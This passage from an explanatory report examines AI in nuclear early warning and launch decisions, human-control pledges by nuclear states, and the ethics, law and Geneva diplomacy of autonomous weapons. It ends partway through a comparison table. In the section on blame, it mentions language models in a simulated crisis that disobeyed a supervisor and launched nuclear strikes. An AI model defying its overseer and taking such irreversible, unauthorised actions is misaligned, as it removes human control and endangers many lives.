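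Perimeter therefore kept a person in the loop, but the leaders had not chosen to trust that person with the decision in that crisis. The machine determined whether the leaders were gone and whether the official could launch. If it was wrong about the leaders, the official might have started a nuclear war while they were alive and trying to phone.

Moscow built it because it feared a *disarming strike*, an attack that would destroy its missiles or kill its leaders before they could retaliate. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. A government that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in that time can preserve its threat of retaliation by launching as soon as its sensors report an attack, or by arranging for retaliation to proceed without its leaders. Both options give software more influence. Adam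 Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand for this reason.

The usual reply is that a state with survivable forces doesn't need to hurry. A missile submarine hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so leaders can wait until they know the attack is real. Britain's plan for an attack that destroys its government is similarly slow. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines with instructions for that situation.

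This reply is a strong argument against launching on warning but a weaker one against Perimeter. The Soviet Union had missile submarines and built the system anyway, because surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their use. Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to launch quickly, since leaders who trusted it could wait out an uncertain alarm. The reply also depends on submarines and mobile missiles staying hidden. Kimball warns that AI could help an enemy find and track them continuously, which would make their owners less sure they could retaliate and more tempted to strike first. If he is right, AI used only for surveillance could lead a rival to automate its launch decisions.

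A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable. A threat to use them against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more credible in an experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they intervened. People found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. For the public sample, described in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), they recruited 800 people and split them roughly equally between the automated and ordinary threats.

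This is a real incentive, but a survey measures how people respond to a description. In an actual crisis, a government would have to convince its opponent that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off. It would also have to accept that any false alarm could set the machine off.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

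Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, though people often describe him as the man who decided not to. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning system had found. If he had reported an attack, they might still have waited for radar confirmation. He kept a false warning from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to judge it.

Early warning is also where AI is most likely to enter nuclear decisions. Existing systems are already partly automated, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. AI could have helped in 1983 if it had compared the satellite data with the radar and the position of the sun. But someone would have had to anticipate that kind of error or train the system on data that included it. Petrov instead drew on a general idea of how a nuclear war would start. *Global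 governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that there is little data for training or testing AI on nuclear crises.

Software can also influence the decision after the warning. Kimball describes a president who has little time and receives a menu of possible strikes devised by algorithms. The president would formally decide, but only among those options. Jensen and his colleagues showed on a small scale how much a menu can leave out. When they added "none of the above" to some questions about arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list.

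*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI can overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. Kimball would keep warning software physically disconnected from launch systems and bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. Disconnecting the systems would stop a computer from launching missiles by itself, but it would not keep a president from believing a false warning. To address that risk, governments would need to test the warning system together with the people who use it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for reviews of AI's risks in every nuclear-armed country.

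### What the nuclear states have promised

On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar. The table shows their statements, taken from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and their votes, as reported by RSIS, on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems.

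| State | Position on human control | UN vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (2026) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | Human political control "at all times" (2022) | Against |
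| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Against |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Israel | No comparable statement | Against |
| North Korea | No comparable statement | Against |

China's joint statement with the United States covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a leader who acts on a false warning from software would still satisfy it. The American and French commitments also cover *informing* the decision, which could include warning and the preparation of options. But they don't specify what the human must do at that stage, so an officer who simply forwards the software's assessment might satisfy them. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the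 Stockholm research institute SIPRI, similarly found that states broadly agree on human control but have not clearly defined which actions it covers.

The United States has committed to human control of nuclear decisions, but for conventional force it advocates only the looser standard of "human judgement" (SIPRI, 2026). In its defence act for 2025, Congress endorsed a policy of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A Senate proposal would ban AI from making launch decisions.

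The UN General Assembly asked for more than most of these promises offer. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution is not legally binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems.

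Those votes show that the nuclear states are unwilling to accept outside rules for the software that warns and advises them. They don't show that any of these governments plans to let a computer launch missiles, and leaders have an obvious interest in keeping that power for themselves. On 4 December 2026, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons again urged the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). As of July, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce that principle.

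## Should a machine be allowed to decide to kill?

Most nuclear-armed states say that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No comparable agreement covers a drone that attacks a tank or a soldier, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for nearly twenty years about whether there should be one. Few of them object to a gun that shoots down missiles, so the dispute is mostly about attacks on equipment (level 2) and, above all, attacks on people (level 3).

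### Does the law of war require a person?

Critics argue that a weapon cannot obey the law of war if it doesn't understand what it sees. Drawing on his service as a US Army Ranger, Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Distinction depends on which of these is true, and the child's outline doesn't show that. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because a target's value depends on the commander's plan and may change within the hour. The weapon also wouldn't recognize when to call off an attack as a precaution.

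Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law of war binds commanders, not weapons. They argue that a commander who sends a drone into an area holding only enemy soldiers, for a short enough time, has already distinguished soldiers from civilians.

The German parliament's research service concluded in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) that autonomous weapons do not violate international law in principle, but that they are limited in their ability to make complex legal judgements.

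The assessment became public on 24 November, while the German army was testing about 100 attack drones in Lithuania. Two journalists drew almost opposite conclusions from it. Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, thought it cast doubt on whether soldiers could lawfully use such drones, while Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, thought it was fairly favourable to them.

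Wiegold supported his position by quoting the finding that the law does not fix which decisions a person must take part in, and that the necessary degree of human intervention depends mainly on what the particular weapon can do. Monroy supported his by reporting the finding that software cannot currently identify and select targets lawfully without human intervention, because this takes "a contextual understanding" that algorithms lack. The two findings are compatible because the law requires a lawful result, and today's software needs a person to achieve it, though less so at sea or in air combat than in a city. If software could achieve that result without a person, this legal reason for keeping one involved would disappear.

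The researchers also discussed drones that lose their radio link. They relayed two proposals, neither of which is settled law. The stricter one would let such a drone attack only a specific target that someone identified beforehand, within a very small area and a very short time. The looser one would limit when and where the weapon can act and require people to predict well enough what will happen there. A drone that hunts for any tank in a marked square would fail the stricter test but might pass the looser one.

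Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich, concluded that the German drones raise no problem of control if soldiers use them correctly. That seems right for a drone that keeps flying towards a tank its operator chose. It is less clear for the HX-2, one of the models in the Lithuanian test. According to Monroy, the HX-2 can reportedly both recognise and attack targets after losing its connection.

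The time limit matters because civilians can enter the area after launch. Suppose a commander knows that an area is empty of civilians at launch, and that civilians wander into it at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That is about 0.2 percent for a shell that lands after a minute, 3 percent for a drone that searches for 20 minutes, and 59 percent for one that circles for nine hours, as the Harpy can. A commander cannot recall a shell either, but civilians are unlikely to arrive before it lands.

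A separate dispute is whether existing law is sufficient. The German government told parliament that armed uncrewed systems face the same legal requirements as any other weapon, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees, arguing that the law treats each attack as the product of one decision, whereas a swarm's attack emerges from interactions among many sensors and drones. He also argues that nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, also considers basic questions unresolved and wants Germany to press for international rules, partly because "human control" still lacks a precise meaning.

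Existing law prohibits the worst uses, such as releasing drones that attack anything moving without knowing who is in the area. The law is much vaguer about borderline cases. It requires people to be sure enough that no civilian will be there but sets no numerical threshold, so each military chooses its own.

### Who is to blame when it goes wrong?

In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when a machine does it.

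Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers built a machine that learns from experience, so they could not predict or control this choice, and they may have warned the army of the risk. The commanding officer did not order the attack on the prisoners. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and a machine that could suffer would deserve the same concern as a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. Yet Sparrow argued that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Without that, an army treats its enemies "like vermin". He compared the machines to child soldiers, who are too young to be blamed but whom no adult fully controls.

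Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers counts against his own view, because the less competent an agent is, the more blame falls on whoever put it in charge. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. A person who hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent for the same reason.

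Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, draws a similar conclusion from a crime by human soldiers. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, an American private, Steven Green, and three others left their post, raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. The officers who left him on duty were also to blame. Schieman argues that a commander who fields a weapon that cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians is to blame in the same way, and that commanders will need more foresight as weapons become more sophisticated.

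The closest legal doctrine is command responsibility, which holds commanders liable when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Oimann notes in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* that the doctrine developed to govern relations between people. A machine does not commit crimes, so its commander has none to punish. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that international criminal law requires intent, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone killed people in a way nobody foresaw. The state is easier to hold to account because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes it responsible for all acts of its armed forces, including launching a drone.

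Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability society has decided to pay for. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is at fault. A regulator may also approve a malaria drug that makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. The maker must answer for those cases, but nobody did wrong by selling the drug.

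This is a reasonable way to treat a weapon, but at the scale of a modern war it could leave wrongful attacks every day for which nobody was to blame. If autonomous drones matched Ukraine's 2025 count of about 2,250 successful strikes a day and a regulator accepted one wrongful attack in 1,000, there would be about two a day. Unlike the patients who take the malaria drug, the people under the drone don't benefit from the risk they bear. Simpson and Müller therefore make fairness the central test, asking who bears the risk and who benefits. They want governments to regulate the design of such weapons, though the regulator would normally be the same government that wants to use them.

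Sparrow's argument is weakest for current weapons. He wrote that existing ones were like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and the drone that hit the wall in Zaporizhzhia fits that description. He was mainly concerned with a machine that acts against its orders for something like reasons of its own. That possibility is less remote than it sounded in 2007, now that language models in a simulated crisis have disobeyed a supervisor and launched nuclear strikes.

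### Is it a distinct wrong to be killed by software?

The dignity argument would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then a UN human-rights investigator, said in a statement quoted on the American legal site Lawfare that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot grasp what it means to kill a person. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), make the Kantian argument that programming a robot to kill treats a rational being as a mere object. Because the victim may well be a soldier whom the enemy can lawfully kill at any time, Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) describes the right at stake as a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely, which better engineering alone cannot secure.

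The usual reply is that an artillery shell doesn't understand anything either. A gunner who fires at coordinates 20 kilometres away may know nothing about the people there, and armies have accepted this for more than a century. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, call the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why a dead combatant's moral claims should depend on whether the killer was a machine or a person.

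The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* grants that death by robot is no more horrible than death by rifle. It objects that moral agents owe one another respect, which a person can show or withhold and a machine cannot. But a commander who marks a square on a map and launches a drone is also a moral agent, as a gunner is. The objection is therefore strongest when the commander's decision is most remote from the death, as when a weapon hunts for weeks for anyone who matches a profile.

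Mines are a poor example for defenders of autonomous weapons. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, mainly because they maim civilians. *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow's reply to Jenkins and Purves, points out that an army can fence and mark a minefield to keep civilians out. Anyone who still objects to such a minefield needs another reason, such as the one Sparrow gave in 2007, that nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom a mine kills.

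Human approval doesn't guarantee respect for the person killed. If killing by machine is wrong because nobody considered the victim as a person, an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds may commit the same wrong. The philosophical paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes instead that a machine shows basic respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. Dignity would then depend on conduct, which engineers could improve and testers could measure. People who think respect requires a mind will not accept this standard.

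The dignity objection is also hard to apply in practice. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) expects militaries to prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomy. Whether a death violated the victim's dignity would then depend on the switch setting, which outsiders could not determine afterwards. The Kargu-2 in Libya raised the same problem.

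### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He argues that a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait for certainty before firing, and it will not take revenge for a dead friend. As Simpson and Müller summarise his position, using such machines is justified if fewer people die than when humans fight.

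The murders in Iraq support the part about human motives. The soldiers got drunk, disguised themselves and sought out a family to kill, which no plausible targeting software would do. The army could also have prevented the crime without robots, by removing a soldier who had repeatedly said what he wanted to do.

Ramos describes a more ordinary mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

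Ramos's account is good evidence that skilled people with time, training and several sources of information still shoot the wrong people. It is weaker evidence for Arkin's argument, because Ramos doesn't blame fear or rage. His information was wrong, and a machine that received the same reports could have made the same mistake. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would let machines inform the decision but not make it, at least in close combat on the ground, although he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

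This suggests that software could provide some of Arkin's benefit without removing anyone if it had the power to block an attack but not to start one. Suppose officers wrongly approve five attacks in 100 and the software blocks nine out of ten of those. The rate of wrongful attacks would then fall to one in 200. However, automation bias could make the officers more careless.

Arkin's own claim is about machines that attack without approval, and Schieman rightly calls it an empirical question. Nobody has published field data that could answer it. Even if all ten drones in the alleged test near Chasiv Yar had attacked and none had hit the wrong target, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attacks without an error. Someone would have to check each attack, which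 is hardest when the drones send back no video. Researchers would also need the error rate of human crews in similar conditions, which armies don't publish either.

A lower error rate would not necessarily save lives. If machines made half as many mistakes per attack but armies attacked three times as often, wrongful attacks would rise by 50 percent.

### Would they make war more likely?

Armies might attack more often with autonomous weapons because governments would risk fewer of their own soldiers, and voters tend to notice dead soldiers more than lost equipment. Critics also fear that machines could start a fight nobody ordered. Suppose two rivals patrol a ceasefire line with drones that attack any armed vehicle that crosses it. A truck takes a wrong turn, one side's drone destroys it, and the other side's drones strike the launch site. A third attack could happen before either government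 learns of the first. In *Stellungnahme*, a statement to the Bundestag, Dahlmann argues that human control helps to contain escalation as well as to assign responsibility.

Sparrow predicted in 2007 that the fear of falling behind a rival would make any such restraint unstable.

Supporters answer that the same weapons can prevent wars. Germany will give its new attack drones first to the brigade it has stationed in Lithuania to deter Russia, and that brigade tests them 20 kilometres from Belarus. A small country cannot match a large neighbour's army, but thousands of cheap drones that keep working when jammed could inflict heavy losses on an invader. A defending country also knows its own territory and can evacuate a border strip, so it can more easily set the limits that the law seems to require.

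Machines may reduce the pressure to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That drone had remote operators, though, so the benefit came from having no crew aboard rather than from autonomy. Similarly, the deterrence argument is a strong case for having many drones that resist jamming, but most of them could attack targets that a person had already chosen.

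There is no well-documented case of an autonomous weapon starting or widening a war. This is only mildly reassuring, because there have been few real tests. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 hit their own side, which had no reason to retaliate, and rivals have rarely both deployed such weapons against each other outside an existing war.

### Which objections could better technology answer?

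*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) separates the question "can they do it?" from the question of dignity. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) similarly distinguishes worries that depend on circumstances, such as states misusing the weapons, from claims that the weapons are wrong in principle. Some objections that depend on circumstances would become stronger as the machines improved.

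| Objection | Effect of better technology | What else could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Software cannot tell soldiers from civilians | Weakens it | Using the weapon only where there are no civilians |
| Software cannot judge proportionality | Weakens it in part, since the value of a target still depends on the commander's aims | Short missions in small areas |
| Nobody is to blame | Fewer accidents, but a more independent machine is harder to blame on anyone | A named officer who must answer for each launch, and compensation from the state |
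| Death by software violates dignity | None, unless conduct alone can show respect | A person who decides on each attack against people |
| Machines could escalate a crisis by accident | Fewer errors, but less time to correct them | Keeping such weapons away from rivals' borders |
| War becomes cheaper | Strengthens it | Political limits on going to war |

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that if campaigners for a ban object mainly to indiscriminate weapons, the weapons will become acceptable once engineers can show that they distinguish civilians from combatants. They would put dignity first. Amanda Sharkey, who also favours a ban, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that dignity is only one reason among many and not the most compelling. Her doubts seem justified, because much of the dignity argument also applies to artillery.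 The objection that autonomous weapons make war cheaper doesn't have this weakness, since it doesn't depend on what a machine can understand.

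## What rules exist, and what do states want?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed the subject at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to draft an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding. For now, the general law of war applies to a drone that picks its own target, as it does to any other weapon. Some militaries, most prominently the American one, have added their own rules.

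### What binds a military now

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply in every war. When states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon, Article 36 of the protocol also requires them to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state does this itself, and the protocol doesn't require it to publish or share the result.

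Russia, China, Britain, France and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that it would conduct legal reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

Legal reviews also work poorly for software that keeps changing. An artillery shell stays the same after lawyers approve it, but a unit with a retraining system like the one Kronshtadt sells can change what its drones recognise between flights. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts that runs the Geneva talks, asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. France later said reviews of modified weapons were among the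 subjects missing from the experts' final report, and the United States said the group had needed more time on them.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It does not require a human in the loop, though officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite it as if it did, according to the American defence site War on the Rocks. For some weapons, it requires two rounds of approval by senior officials on top of the checks that every weapon goes through.

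For a proposed weapon, the process works roughly like this:

1. Officials decide whether the weapon is autonomous. A drone with only terminal guidance is not, so it needs no senior review.
2. They check whether an exemption applies.
3. If none does, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development starts. They are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering.
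4. Before the military fields the weapon, a similar panel must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

Most of the exemptions are for defence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists supervised weapons that attack objects to protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jammer, are also exempt. These exemptions cover much of level 1, stopping incoming munitions, as long as an operator supervises. They don't cover a gun that automatically shoots at people climbing a base's fence, because they apply only to weapons used against objects.

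The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process, though not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). How often anyone has used the process is unclear. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no programme had met the criteria or those that had were given waivers, and it could not determine whether any weapon had gone through the review since. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analyst at the think tank CSIS called the review "incredibly rigorous", which may be true of the procedure on paper. A demanding review could also have discouraged officers from proposing such weapons, which would leave no public record.

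The 2023 version of the Directive still seems to be in force. On 8 June 2026, Weaver (2026) reported that President Trump was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. More than six weeks later, Just Security was still calling for an update to the Directive's definitions, so the order does not appear to have replaced them. A deputy secretary who wanted to move faster wouldn't need a new directive, because the waiver already exists and the Pentagon decides for itself what is urgent.

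### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. They have added five, most recently in 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and set up an expert group in 2016. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for obeying the law. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed states that want a treaty to work on the same text as states that don't.

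Support for negotiations grew quickly. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Varella, *Make It or Break It*, 2025). A year later the number was 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of the 76 were parties to the Convention, or about 55 percent of its membership.

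The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Earlier that day its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. A Kargu-2 with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its crew always chose the targets.

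In den Bosch also distinguished, much as the Pentagon does, between a formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a category of targets from which the system chooses. The definition therefore covers a drone sent to attack any tank in a marked square.

According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of these changes at the last minute. Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, and a post from the Lieber Institute argues that the report does little more than repeat existing law.

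### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The report left the next step to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Governments set out what they wanted at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how.
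- The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice.
- Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and could win broad support. It took no position on whether the result should be binding.
- France was ready for negotiations but would accept another mandate if others could not agree to that. A joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had also pointed to Article 8 of the Convention, its procedure for amendments and new protocols, as an option.
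- Austria and South Africa wanted negotiations and said that more discussion would not be enough.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador and the incoming chair of the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a compromise on timing. Under his proposal, states would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a draft in 2027.

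Six days later the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, called on the Convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

That vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. A better guide is the count that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made during the conference and reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This count may also overstate support. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and a government that is open to negotiating may still refuse to sign.

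The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Peru's proposal nevertheless had a clear majority behind it early in the week. It then shrank in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed closely. He plainly favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is specific:

| When | Wording under discussion | Effect |
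|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | New law, if everyone agreed on it |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Put both the task and the result in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
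| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Binding force left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No promise of negotiations, prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Under the final wording, the experts will draft their text in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

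Løvold objects that the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules, but they would have had one under Peru's proposal too, because the Convention's members adopt protocols by consensus. The majority gave up an agreed goal, so if the talks produce voluntary guidelines in 2028, nobody can complain that Russia or the United States broke a promise to deliver a protocol.

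Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. They could agree on a stricter text without Russia and the United States, but it would bind only the states that joined. In September, South Korea and India warned against splitting the talks for roughly this reason, as did South Africa, which wants a negotiated result.

### What the Red Cross, Washington and Beijing want

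The Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, August 2026) proposes adding two prohibitions and a set of limits to the draft.

One prohibition, which was already in the draft, forbids the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other would forbid weapons that are triggered by people's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. This would rule out level 3, attacking people, including the drone that attacks anything moving in a square. A drone that attacks tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

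The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its argument covers soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, as well as civilians. Critics could cite the parts of the Ukrainian front where few civilians remain, but there are many such soldiers at the front. The ICRC adds that police forces, armed groups and terrorists might also acquire these weapons.

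Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a drone finds it. The rule would make these weapons less useful, since soldiers often travel in ordinary vans, but an army could still attack those vans with piloted drones.

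The United States starts from the view that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the arguments that US delegates repeat in Geneva. They say a new standard would add nothing because commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain responsible for it. They also say that no single threshold could suit both a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city, and that fixed rules would hold back American forces while their adversaries ignored them. The last argument would be much weaker if a treaty also bound the adversaries and others could verify their compliance.

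China's public position is less clear. In September it told the preparatory meeting that it supports "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. Its statement was more favorable to new rules than the American or Russian statements, and China was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October.

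But China's own proposal would ban very little. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating acceptable ones. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. Russia's V2U drones without modems may have several of the features, but there is no sign that they learn in flight.

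### Control and judgment in practice

The Red Cross and many states want "meaningful human control", which means people must understand, limit and answer for each use of force. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

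For many weapons, the two standards give the same result. The table compares the Pentagon's rules with the Red Cross proposal, which is more precise than most versions of meaningful human control. The table assumes each use is otherwise lawful.

| Use | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control (Red Cross proposal) |
|---|---|---|
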